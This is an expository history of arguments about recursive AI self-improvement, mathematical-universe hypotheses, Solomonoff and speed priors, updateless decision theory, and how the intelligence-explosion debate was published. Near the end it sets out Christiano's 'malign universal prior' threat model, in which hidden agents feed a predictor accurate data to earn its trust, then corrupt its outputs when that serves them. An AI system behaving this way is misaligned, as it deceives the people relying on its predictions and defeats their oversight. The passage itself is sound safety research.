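By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for economists to try to directly measure the returns Yudkowsky had discussed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made the attempt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They trace the economics of the subject to Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2017 paper and an early takeoff model from 2023, and list Hanson's 2008 article among other relevant works.

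They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than Good's. A machine that can do all AI research does not guarantee either one, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

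Their estimate starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same level of capability with half the computing power. It works as follows:

1. Efficiency has tripled every year, while research effort, including computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled. Each tripling of efficiency has therefore required a tripling of effort.
2. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.
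3. To keep up the pace unaided, the improved systems would have to supply the extra effort. Seven more points would have to triple research effort, which comes to about 15 per cent per point.

To see how close AI was to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models that were 16 points apart, one from February 2025 and one from 2026. Staff at Anthropic had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even at face value, this is only 9 per cent per point. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, they would have had to be nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be strengthening.

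That conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also report an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures hold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, which is one of the figures they need most.

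Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. If AI speeds up only one part of a training process, the rest becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. The gains from some improvements are also limited. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" and think narrow abilities, such as writing code and optimising algorithms, are more likely to accelerate soon than the broad abilities that most of the economy needs.

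Revenue could strengthen the feedback, because more capable systems earn more and companies can spend the money on chips and data. In an April 2026 working paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek give a general condition for growth to accelerate when several such loops reinforce one another. This revives Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, because chips and revenue come from the wider economy and a single project cannot produce them.

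*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research. If two experiments each take a month and the second depends on the result of the first, a thousand extra researchers cannot finish both in less than two months. Solomonoff, by contrast, had assumed in his equations that a hundred times as many researchers would make computers cheaper a hundred times as fast.

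## Mathematical-universe hypotheses and their reception

Solomonoff is better known for a method of prediction he published in 1964 than for his growth equations. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. In the late 1990s this weighting became central to a separate debate about whether all possible universes exist. Much of that debate took place on a mailing list, but its boldest claim also appeared in an established physics journal within about two years of being first drafted.

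### Three claims about other universes

Many physicists take some kind of parallel universe seriously without believing that every possible universe exists. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) sorts parallel-universe proposals into four levels, and only Level IV is his own. Schmidhuber's computable universes are a separate proposal.

| Claim | What exists | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
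| Level I | Regions of our own space too distant for light to have reached us | Infinite space, with matter distributed so that every arrangement occurs somewhere |
| Level II | Regions with other particles or physical constants, under the same fundamental equations | Cosmic inflation, a burst of rapid expansion, that keeps producing new regions |
| Level III | Other branches of the quantum wave function | Quantum mechanics that holds without exception |
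| Schmidhuber's | Every universe that a program can compute | A computation that runs all programs |
| Level IV (Tegmark's) | Every mathematical structure | Mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing |

Levels I to III are the ordinary physical multiverses, which follow from theories that physicists can test in other ways. Tegmark compares them to the inside of a black hole, which nobody can observe from outside but physicists accept because general relativity has passed other tests. Someone can accept all three levels and still think only one set of fundamental equations describes anything real.

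Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one computer. The first program gets every other step of computing time, the second gets every other remaining step, and so on. After a million steps, the first program has run for half a million, the tenth for just under a thousand and the twentieth for about one. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and the inhabitants of a slowly computed universe notice nothing because their clocks and thoughts slow down too. Schmidhuber assumed that time in each universe moves in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each step.

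Tegmark's *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, written in 1996 and published in *Annals of Physics* in 1998, proposed the broader claim that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He meant that if a structure is complex enough to contain observers, they will perceive their world as real. Nothing has to run such a universe. He later pointed out that a complete description of our universe and all its quantum branches might fit on a memory stick, and thought it absurd that the universe's reality could depend on whether anyone owned the stick.

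The two proposals overlap a good deal. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber noted that one program can list every theorem that follows from every set of axioms, so his computation covers Tegmark's structures in a sense. Tegmark's structures also cover Schmidhuber's computations, because ordinary number theory can encode every computation. The proposals differ over structures that no program can describe, such as those that depend on real numbers whose infinitely many digits follow no pattern. Schmidhuber thought it unclear whether Tegmark meant to include them.

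Others had suggested before Tegmark and Schmidhuber that all possible worlds exist. Tegmark cites the philosophers Robert Nozick, who called a similar idea the principle of fecundity, and David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Schmidhuber credits his brother Christof, who declared in 1981, aged 17, that the universe is a mathematical structure and its observers are substructures of it.

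### From an external reality to a mathematical one

In 1998 Tegmark argued mainly that the alternatives were arbitrary. If only some mathematical structures exist physically, something must distinguish them. Why should there be a world in which a proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and none in which it is 1,996 times as heavy? If all structures exist, nobody has to answer such questions. In 2007 he added a more ambitious argument:

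1. There is an external physical reality completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of that reality must make sense to any intelligent being, including aliens and computers that share none of our concepts. It therefore cannot rely on words such as "particle", whose meaning depends on human understanding. Tegmark calls this kind of meaning "baggage".
3. A description without baggage contains only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what mathematicians call a structure.
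4. Two structures with exactly the same relations are the same structure. If physical reality matches a mathematical structure exactly, it therefore is that structure.

Tegmark illustrates step 3 with a set of two elements. One person writes 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Another writes even + even = even, even + odd = odd and odd + odd = even. The symbols differ but the pattern is identical, so both people have described the same structure.

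Some interpreters of quantum mechanics reject step 1 because they hold that there is no reality without observation. More physicists might hesitate at step 2, which assumes that a complete description is possible. Piet Hut, Mark Alford and Tegmark disagreed about this in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (2006). Tegmark thought that the present framework of physics would eventually cover everything. Hut expected a very different future physics to come arbitrarily close to reality, while Alford doubted that any framework would capture all of it.

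The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield objected to step 4 in *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a discussion of Tegmark's popular book of the same name. He accepted that there is an external reality and that it must have a description free of subjective ingredients. From this he concluded only that the physical world *instantiates* a mathematical structure. A wooden chess set and a chess program can instantiate the same game without being identical to it.

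Tegmark had considered the reply that the universe is made of stuff that a structure describes perfectly but that also has non-mathematical properties. He objected that such properties would by definition have no observable effects. Butterfield has the better case here, because the lack of observable effects gives physicists a good reason to ignore these properties but does not prove that they do not exist, and Tegmark had claimed to derive his conclusion from step 1.

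Butterfield pointed out that even if our universe is a mathematical structure, concluding that all the others exist requires a further premise, Platonism about mathematics, the view that all possible mathematical structures exist. He accepted this premise, but Alford did not. Alford compared the feeling that mathematics is "out there" to the way an ungrammatical sentence in one's own language simply sounds wrong. He also imagined aliens who test Fermat's last theorem on millions of examples, declare it true, and see little value in our proofs. Gil Jannes, in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009), called Tegmark's position "extreme mathematical realism" and argued for a moderate alternative on which mathematics is at least partly a human construction.

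### The measure problem

If every structure exists, an observer needs some way to work out what to expect next. In 1998, Tegmark proposed giving every structure equal weight, taking all the cases that fit what the observer has seen so far, and finding the proportion in which a given observation follows. If ten structures fit and the sun rises tomorrow in seven of them, the chance of a sunrise is 70 per cent.

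Equal weights work for ten structures but not for infinitely many, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose each structure has weight ε. If ε is greater than zero, the total passes 1 as soon as there are more than 1/ε structures. If ε is zero, the weights of a countable infinity of structures add up to zero. Schmidhuber made this objection in 2000, concluding that nobody can assign equal non-zero probability to all mathematical structures.

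Counting proportions along a list does not help, because the answer depends on the order of the list. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, half of all whole numbers are even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on, which also includes every whole number, only a third are even. In the same way, the proportion of universes with a sunrise tomorrow could be almost anything.

A theory of this kind therefore needs a measure, a rule for how much each universe counts. Tegmark recognised in 1998 that he needed "some form of measure" to determine which structures are typical, but he did not supply one. Without it, his hypothesis cannot yield probabilities.

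### The universal prior and its costs

Solomonoff's weighting, the universal prior, provides a measure for computable universes. Imagine choosing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The weight of a universe with history s is the chance of hitting on a program that produces it:

P(s) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output s

Each program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the total weight from exceeding 1, even though there are infinitely many programs. A program 10 bits shorter than another weighs 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much, and one 100 bits shorter weighs about 10³⁰ times as much. Schmidhuber used the prior in 1997 to argue that a short program probably runs our universe, because the universe has been regular so far.

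The prior also gives a reason to expect that regularity to continue. Some programs follow our laws of physics until midnight and then print n random bits. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of these bits, but specifying one takes n extra bits, which divides each program's weight by 2ⁿ, so the two effects cancel. The programs must also specify that the laws stop at midnight. If this takes 20 bits, all the lawless futures together have about a millionth of the weight of the lawful one.

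One drawback of this answer is that nobody can calculate the prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt, and no general method can determine this. One can only run more programs for longer and raise the estimate as they halt.

The weights also depend on the programming language. Schmidhuber answered that changing the language changes them by at most a constant factor, because a fixed translation program converts one language into another. The factor does not grow with the length of the history, so enough data will outweigh it. But if the translator is 100 bits long, the factor can be as large as 10³⁰. This matters little when predicting the next item in a very long sequence, but it could completely change an estimate of how common universes like ours are.

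Another drawback of the prior is that it leaves out structures that no program can describe. Tegmark accepted a version of this restriction in 2007. His Computable Universe Hypothesis holds that a structure exists only if its relations can be computed by programs that always halt. A structure that takes n bits to specify could then have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. He admitted that "virtually all" successful theories of physics violate the hypothesis because they use real numbers, but argued that space and time might only look continuous, since nobody had measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits. The restriction also weakened his original case, because he now had to explain why computable structures exist and others do not. He suspected that the others were never properly defined.

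Finally, the prior is an additional assumption, because even if all computable universes exist, their weights need not match the results of coin flips. The Great Programmer's schedule, for example, gives the twentieth program half as much computing time as the nineteenth, even if they are equally long. Weighting universes by their share of computing time would give quite different probabilities.

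In 2000, Schmidhuber proposed another weighting, the speed prior, which also penalises universes that take a long time to compute. Its central postulate is that everything the fastest method of computing all universes cannot compute within time t has a combined probability proportional to 1/t. Schmidhuber argued that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, must follow some short, fast program that nobody has found, because true randomness would take infinite resources. He also calculated that our universe has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it already has, provided that its later stages are not much easier to compute than its early ones.

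The prediction about decay contradicts the usual understanding of quantum mechanics. Finding the program would be strong evidence for the prediction, but failing to find it would prove little, because Schmidhuber could set no limit on how long the search might take. The speed prior has also been useful in work unrelated to other universes. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adopts a finite version of it as a more practical basis for prediction than Solomonoff's prior, but acknowledges that the finite version is not guaranteed to approach the full one.

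### Argument on the everything-list

Dai started the everything-list in January 1998 after noticing that Tegmark and Schmidhuber had expressed similar ideas without citing each other. In his announcement, he proposed questions for the list, including what the set of all possible universes is and what probability distribution to use for the universe one is in. The second question is the measure problem, which members therefore discussed from the start.

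Both men used the list to get comments on their work. Schmidhuber (2000), in *on formally describable universes and measures*, announced *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* to members and asked for corrections and simpler proofs. Some of the paper's text began as replies to members' posts, according to its acknowledgements. Tegmark (2007), in *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*, told members that their interest had kept him going despite "discouragement from mainstream academia". He had submitted the sequel to *Foundations of Physics* four days earlier, so members were commenting while the journal was considering it.

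Much of the criticism concerned Gödel's theorems. Tegmark worried that if nobody can be completely sure that arithmetic is consistent, a universe made of mathematics might not be well defined. To avoid this problem, he required programs that always halt. Bruno Marchal, a logician and one of the list's most active members, called Tegmark's worry a common misreading of Gödel. He wrote that Gödel's theorems give no reason to expect a proof that 0 = 1, and that mathematicians have proved arithmetic consistent by other methods. Tegmark answered in a footnote to his revised paper that those methods rely on stronger axioms, which are arguably more open to doubt.

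Schmidhuber sent Tegmark 18 comments, eight of them marked "serious", and copied them to the list. He thought Gödel's theorems posed no obstacle, since a universe can have a complete description even if its inhabitants can ask questions they cannot answer. He mainly objected that Tegmark's halting requirement excluded too much.

One of Tegmark's examples shows the difference. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A program can search for a pair above some number n and halt when it finds one, but it will run forever if there is none. Tegmark's hypothesis therefore excludes a structure that depends on whether such a pair exists, unless some other program always halts with the answer. Schmidhuber would let the program start with the answer "no" and change it to "yes" if it finds a pair. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right,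 although an observer may never know whether it is final. He counted anything that a program can describe in this way as a possible universe.

Marchal's deeper objection was to an assumption Tegmark and Schmidhuber shared, that an observer lives in a single structure or program. If a computer could reproduce a person's mind exactly, infinitely many computations pass through that person's present mental state, and the person cannot tell which of them they are in. On this view, nobody belongs to one particular universe, and any laws of physics have to emerge from all those computations together.

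These exchanges were as technical as a lot of refereed criticism, and Schmidhuber's comments go through Tegmark's paper almost page by page. But the exchanges had a small audience. Schmidhuber expected that "probably nobody" would read his comments to the end, and Tegmark told him he was one of the few people likely to read the paper.

### Is the hypothesis testable, or even meaningful?

Tegmark has always said that his theory makes predictions. In 1998 he predicted that our universe would turn out to be the most typical structure that fits our observations, and that those observations would be the most typical ones compatible with our existence. A single unlikely result could count against his theory, just as it can count against quantum mechanics if a physicist observes a spin measurement outcome that quantum mechanics gives a chance of less than one in a thousand.

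Tegmark once thought he had refuted his own hypothesis, because space could have any number of dimensions and three seemed suspiciously low. He then learned of the physicist Paul Ehrenfest's argument that atoms would be unstable in more than three dimensions. If observers need atoms, they should expect to live in a space with no more than three. This is a real test of the hypothesis, but a lenient one, since Tegmark already knew that space has three dimensions and could look for a reason why observers need that number.

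In 2007 Tegmark added the prediction that physicists would keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. The computer scientist Aaronson, in a 2014 blog post titled *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, thought this prediction was much too weak. He asked how anyone would recognise a discovery that mathematics could not describe, or write a paper about it. He also complained that Tegmark could count either elegant or messy laws of physics as support, since elegant laws would show that the universe is mathematical and messy ones would show that they are a random choice among those that permit life.

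Aaronson recommended the book warmly but thought the hypothesis "basically devoid of content". He did not dispute that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, meaning that the two match exactly. He objected that nothing observable follows from saying that it *is* one, or that all other mathematical structures exist too. His case centred on the measure problem. He asked what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds that contain only a single cube. Even with the universal prior, answering requires choosing a programming language and deciding whether a cube needs faces or only edges, and whether two programs that produce the same cube count as one universe or two.

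Tegmark had conceded part of this in 2007, writing that there was no obvious candidate for the right way to encode structures as bits. Schmidhuber called that statement "misleading" because of the constant-factor result. Both are right, but about different uses of the prior. The choice of language matters less as an observer collects data, but there is no data to outweigh it when the question is how common cubes are.

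Tegmark's other defence was that cosmologists had not solved the measure problem for Level II either, so it was hardly a reason to reject Level IV alone. Aaronson would agree that the problem is shared, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks theorists have repeatedly taken a real scientific idea, such as inflation, and extended it until they faced a measure problem and could no longer make useful predictions.

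*The Mathematical Universe* also answers some weaker objections. One is that if everything imaginable exists, there must be a universe with an all-powerful God who can enter all the others. Tegmark replied that his hypothesis covers only things with a mathematical definition, which many imaginable things lack. The physicist Don Page argued that contradictory structures cannot exist together, since one might assert that spacetime exists and another that it doesn't. Tegmark replied that structures don't assert anything, so there is no contradiction if one contains spacetime and another doesn't.

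Critics also called the hypothesis extravagant. Tegmark and Schmidhuber both replied that an ensemble can be much simpler than a typical member. For example, one line of code can print every whole number by counting upwards forever, while a program that prints one particular million-digit number usually needs more than three million bits. By this argument, anyone who measures simplicity by description length should prefer all universes to one.

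Marcus Hutter pointed out in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), which the journal *Algorithms* published in 2010, that this leaves out the observer's location in the ensemble, which is needed to predict anything. Picking out one million-digit number from the list of all whole numbers takes the same three million bits that the short program seemed to save. Hutter proposed judging a theory by its own length plus that of the information needed to locate the observer. By this standard, the bare claim that everything exists has almost no predictive value and no advantage over a theory that states our laws of physics.

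Others objected to the kind of explanation Tegmark offered. *String Theory*, a paper on how that theory gradually becomes metaphysics, calls his ensemble "the most extreme answer" to its questions. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) raises the possibility that Tegmark had replaced a god of the gaps with a "mathematics-of-the-gaps", invoking mathematics wherever physicists have no explanation.

### Refereed standing

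Tegmark's two main papers on the hypothesis both went through journal review. *Annals of Physics* published the first, and *Foundations of Physics* accepted the second in September 2007, after revisions, and published it in 2008. *Foundations of Physics* also published Tegmark's joint paper with Hut and Alford, as well as Jannes's criticism. Some of the sharpest objections came from Butterfield, writing in an online mathematics magazine, and Aaronson, writing on his own blog.

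Schmidhuber's publication record is more mixed. His 1997 paper was a chapter in a Springer volume, and *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* was a technical report from his institute. According to the reference list of *The New AI*, he published the report's first six sections in 2002. The sections on description length appeared in the *International Journal of Foundations of Computer Science*, and the work on the speed prior appeared at a conference on learning theory. The list includes no later publication of the seventh section, on the consequences for physics. Referees in computer science had therefore approved the mathematics, which does not depend on whether other universes exist.

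For decades, no specialist journal published a comparable statement of the intelligence explosion argument. Good published his as a chapter in a series, and Chalmers's article appeared 45 years later in a journal of consciousness studies. The comparison counts against the idea that academics ignored whatever people discussed on futurist mailing lists, since the same people were also discussing mathematical universes. It doesn't show that physicists found Tegmark's idea more convincing. He was a working cosmologist who could express the idea in the language of his field, and he still felt discouraged.

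### Decision theory and AI safety

The debate had its most lasting practical influence on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In August 2009 Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He described an agent that cares about a list of programs, each of which may be a whole universe. The agent may appear in many of them at once. For each input it might receive, it gives the output that would lead to the best set of histories across all the programs. The theory is called updateless because the agent never discards a program based on what it has observed.

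The standard example involves a fair coin and a reliable predictor. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that considers only the world it now knows it is in will refuse, because paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An updateless agent compares policies from before the coin toss. A policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so it pays.

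Paying seems odd if the heads world never happened. It seems less odd if all possible worlds exist, because an agent then learns from an observation where it is, and the other worlds remain as real as before. Dai used Tegmark's Level IV multiverse as one of his examples, but the theory doesn't depend on it, because an agent can plan in the same way over worlds it regards as merely possible.

Dai still needed a weight for each program. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, posted later in 2009, he considered the possibility that all worlds are real and that the weights represent how much an agent cares about each one. This would turn the measure problem from a question of fact into one of values, so there would be no need to find the one correct measure. The drawback is that two people who gave different chances of a sunrise would no longer disagree about the world, and neither could be mistaken.

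Later researchers adopted the theory for reasons unrelated to cosmology, as Demski and his colleagues did in their work on trusting modified successors.

The universal prior reached AI safety by another route. Researchers often use it as an idealised model of a perfect predictor, as Hutter did in AIXI. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a predictor might be dangerous:

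1. The predictor considers every program that reproduces its data so far, and the shorter ones carry more weight.
2. Some short programs compute a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves.
3. The inhabitants may work out that predictors elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and that whatever they write in some easily specified place affects its predictions.
4. They could therefore reproduce a predictor's data accurately to gain its trust, then change the output at a moment when a false prediction would serve their own aims.

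The danger depends on how much weight these programs have. A program that models our universe directly has to specify our laws of physics and then locate the predictor's data. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, while specifying the other universe, the place where its inhabitants write, and the predictor they target takes 980. The program that models the other universe then has about a million times as much weight. If the figures were reversed, it would have almost no effect on the predictions. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may again depend on the programming language.

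The other universes do not have to exist for Christiano's argument to work, because the predictor responds to what the programs would output. The more serious objection is that no real system can use the universal prior. A prior that penalises long computations, such as Schmidhuber's, would count heavily against a program that has to simulate a civilisation's whole history. But it would also penalise an honest program that computes our own universe from the beginning, so the penalty helps most if the predictor can find fast, honest shortcuts.

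Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and the title became the usual name for the problem. In 2024 David Matolcsi argued on LessWrong that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff's prior, because any reasoner that thinks it may be in a simulation has to consider that whoever runs the simulation might want to influence its conclusions. If he is right, replacing the universal prior with a more practical one would not by itself remove the danger.

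## Informal and refereed work compared

Unlike Tegmark, people who wrote about the intelligence explosion mostly published outside the established journals of their fields. The table below lists fifteen of the main texts on the intelligence explosion and machine self-improvement. One is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a 2008 blog debate that MIRI later published as a book. Another is a chapter from *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection by Eden, Moor and colleagues that printed critics' replies to most of its chapters.

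| Year | Text | Author's position | Venue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good on ultraintelligent machines | Statistician at Oxford | *Advances in Computers* | Chapter in an edited series, refereeing unknown |
| 1983 | Lenat on EURISKO | Computer scientist at Stanford | *Artificial Intelligence* | Refereed |
| 1985 | Solomonoff's growth equations | Independent researcher | *Human Systems Management* | Journal special issue, refereeing unclear |
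| 1993 | Vinge on the coming singularity | Mathematician at San Diego State | Symposium co-sponsored by NASA | Symposium paper, refereeing unknown |
| 1998 | Bostrom on when superintelligence might arrive | Doctoral student in philosophy | *International Journal of Future Studies* | Journal article, refereeing unclear |
| 2003 | Schmidhuber on Gödel machines | Researcher at a Swiss AI institute | The institute's technical reports | Self-published at first |
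| 2008 | Omohundro on AI drives | Founder of a small AI company | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Refereed by specialists |
| 2008 | Hanson on the economics of the singularity | Economist at George Mason | *IEEE Spectrum* | Invited magazine article |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Economist; MIRI researcher | Overcoming Bias | Posts, then a self-published book |
| 2009 | Horvitz and Selman's interim report | Microsoft Research; Cornell | AAAI | Panel report, no sign of outside review |
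| 2010 | Chalmers's analysis | Philosopher at a university | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Article in a refereed journal |
| 2012 | Tipler's symposium article | Physicist at Tulane | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Commentary, refereeing unclear |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | MIRI staff | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Refereed chapter |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky on returns to reinvested intelligence | MIRI researcher | MIRI technical report | Self-published |
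| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Philosopher at Oxford | Oxford University Press | Book from a press that normally consults outside readers |

Independent experts probably reviewed five of the fifteen listed texts before publication: those by Lenat, Omohundro, Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Bostrom's book. Lenat reported on a working program, and the other four texts date from 2008 or later. So for more than forty years after Good's paper, none of the listed texts on his argument was clearly refereed.

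An academic post was not a reliable guide to whether someone's work was refereed. Good, Vinge and Hanson all had one, but Good published in a series, Vinge at a symposium and Hanson in a magazine. Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Salamon had no such post, but their work passed review. Refereed work was not always more rigorous either. Solomonoff and Schmidhuber stated their assumptions more exactly than almost anyone else on the list, in texts that may not have been refereed when they first appeared.

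This pattern depends heavily on which texts the table includes. The 2012 symposium on Chalmers and the volume *Singularity Hypotheses* together contain 45 articles and chapters, excluding the editors' overview. Listing them all would make the debate look like an academic one that began in 2012. If mailing-list messages were included, the academic work would be a tiny fraction of the table. The table also favours texts that later writers remembered, which probably makes the informal work look better than it was, because bad posts tend to be forgotten.

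### Where the informal discussion took place

The Extropians list was the earliest large venue. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, some 2,000 people sent it 130,000 messages over about eight years. They wrote about Mars, cryonics and politics as well as AI. Subscribers included Minsky, Bostrom and Hanson, so the list always had some connection to universities.

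Yudkowsky founded a second list, SL4 (short for "shock level four"), for people who already took the most extreme future technologies seriously. Wei Dai's postings give a rough idea of how the conversation moved. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted on Extropians from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009. He started an SL4 thread on "supergoal stability" in 2002, eleven years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote their formal report on whether an agent's goals survive self-modification. In 2010 he told the everything-list that its membership overlapped with people interested in the singularity, and introduced its members to LessWrong.

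Overcoming Bias and LessWrong were blogs, which made long arguments easier to find and link to. LessWrong readers could also vote on posts. The Singularity Summits, the Singularity Institute's public conferences, reached a different audience. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, told the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky that he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas (GiveWell 2011). Muehlhauser later named Chalmers as one of the people the Summits had drawn in.

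Blog comments are public and reach the author within hours, whereas a referee's report takes months and usually stays private. However, an editor can require an author to answer a referee, while bloggers are free to ignore comments. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is a LessWrong page that collects objections and gives a short response to each. Its full response to the objection that we would have seen an intelligence explosion by now if one were possible is "Not true," for which an editor would presumably have requested a reason.

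The same page is also a rough guide to how little refereed criticism existed. It illustrates the objections with 17 quotations:

- eight from brief statements that technology leaders gave to a magazine
- six from blog posts or comments
- one from a popular book
- two from academic articles, by the philosophers J. R. Lucas and John Searle

Lucas and Searle were arguing about whether a machine could have a mind like ours. Neither quotation is about what would happen if a machine became better than people at designing machines.

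### MIRI's publications

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, at first published mainly on its own website. This began to change around 2008, when Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. By 2012 its staff had written three chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses*. Muehlhauser and Salamon intended theirs as a brief review for newcomers and for readers with expertise in only some of the relevant fields, and a mailing list reached few people in either group.

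From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics. At an October 2013 meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Paul Christiano was developing work from a November 2012 workshop on how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Muehlhauser mentioned finding technical people who might want to attend later workshops.

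Yudkowsky had already explained part of the thinking in the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He told prospective donors to judge him on whether he was likely to identify "good math problems to solve", and said he had never claimed to be good at managing people. Working on mathematics also helped an organisation with few credentials, because a logician can check a proof without holding any view on the intelligence explosion. Even so, MIRI released both 2013 reports discussed earlier without outside refereeing.

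### Karnofsky's criticism

Karnofsky had followed the institute for some years. In a 2010 post on the blog of GiveWell, which he co-founded, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the institute was a good use of donations. He explained why in a May 2012 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It became the site's most upvoted article to that point, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

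He made three main objections to the institute's argument:

1. Even an AI with a carefully designed "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous to switch on. If the institute built one, and a hundred experts checked the proof that it was safe, he would still expect disaster with a probability above 90 per cent, because plans this complex usually fail without testing.
2. The institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the best route and start driving. An advanced AI could likewise list its options and leave the decision to people.
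3. The scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. Specialised programs might transform the world first and make today's theories of safety irrelevant.

Karnofsky discussed recursive self-improvement under the second objection. Supporters had told him that a program which rewrites itself must end up as an agent. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also noted that self-improving algorithms had not caused many "explosions" in software so far. This was fair about the programs of 2012, but Good's argument concerns a machine better than its human designers, and no such machine existed.

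Karnofsky was just as critical of how the institute worked. It seemed to publish little per person, its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and it had few impressive endorsements. He thought its supporters tended to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning when they should have been improving their arguments. He had read a very large share of the institute's publications and found no clear answer to any of his three objections.

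Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed, saying the complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the organisation was going through "comprehensive changes". He and Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would have its own safety problems, and that comparing it with other designs was part of the work they wanted to fund. The institute sent Karnofsky 13,940 words of official response, though he had offered to read up to 50,000.

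Some readers of Muehlhauser's reply were disappointed. One counted at least ten passages where he referred to further arguments in conversations, in people's heads or in work still to come. Much of the institute's case was evidently unpublished, so outsiders could neither check nor cite it.

Karnofsky published his criticism on a forum, without referees. He objected to named premises, and his criticism was more specific than the AAAI panel's report.

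### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Eden and colleagues, who edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, wanted to bring the informal and refereed literatures together. They hoped to move beyond "the sometimes wild speculations of the blogosphere" and frame the hypothesis as a claim that evidence could refute, so they sent contributors fifteen questions, including what would count against the hypothesis and what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

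Of the 19 chapters after the overview, 17 have at least one printed reply and four have two. The editors often paired people who disagreed. Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Yudkowsky to two authors who believed that technological progress was slowing down, and Kurzweil to a forecaster who rejected his trends. But most of the replies are no longer than two pages, which leaves little room for detailed criticism.

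The two sides also tended to discuss different hypotheses. The chapters in the first part mostly defend Good's feedback process. In the part on scepticism, Theodore Modis argues that technologies follow S-shaped curves and level off, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti claim that change is already slowing. Diane Proudfoot compares belief in the singularity to a religion. The editors say that Modis and Proudfoot focus on Kurzweil. The AAAI panel's interim report, reprinted in the same part, does address the intelligence explosion.

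The editors' own definition contributed to this by treating a text as relevant if it combined acceleration with a discontinuity in human history. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wrote the opening chapter of the first part, said they did not assume exponential trends, a continuation of Moore's law or even accelerating progress in AI, so refuting Kurzweil's curves would not refute their argument.

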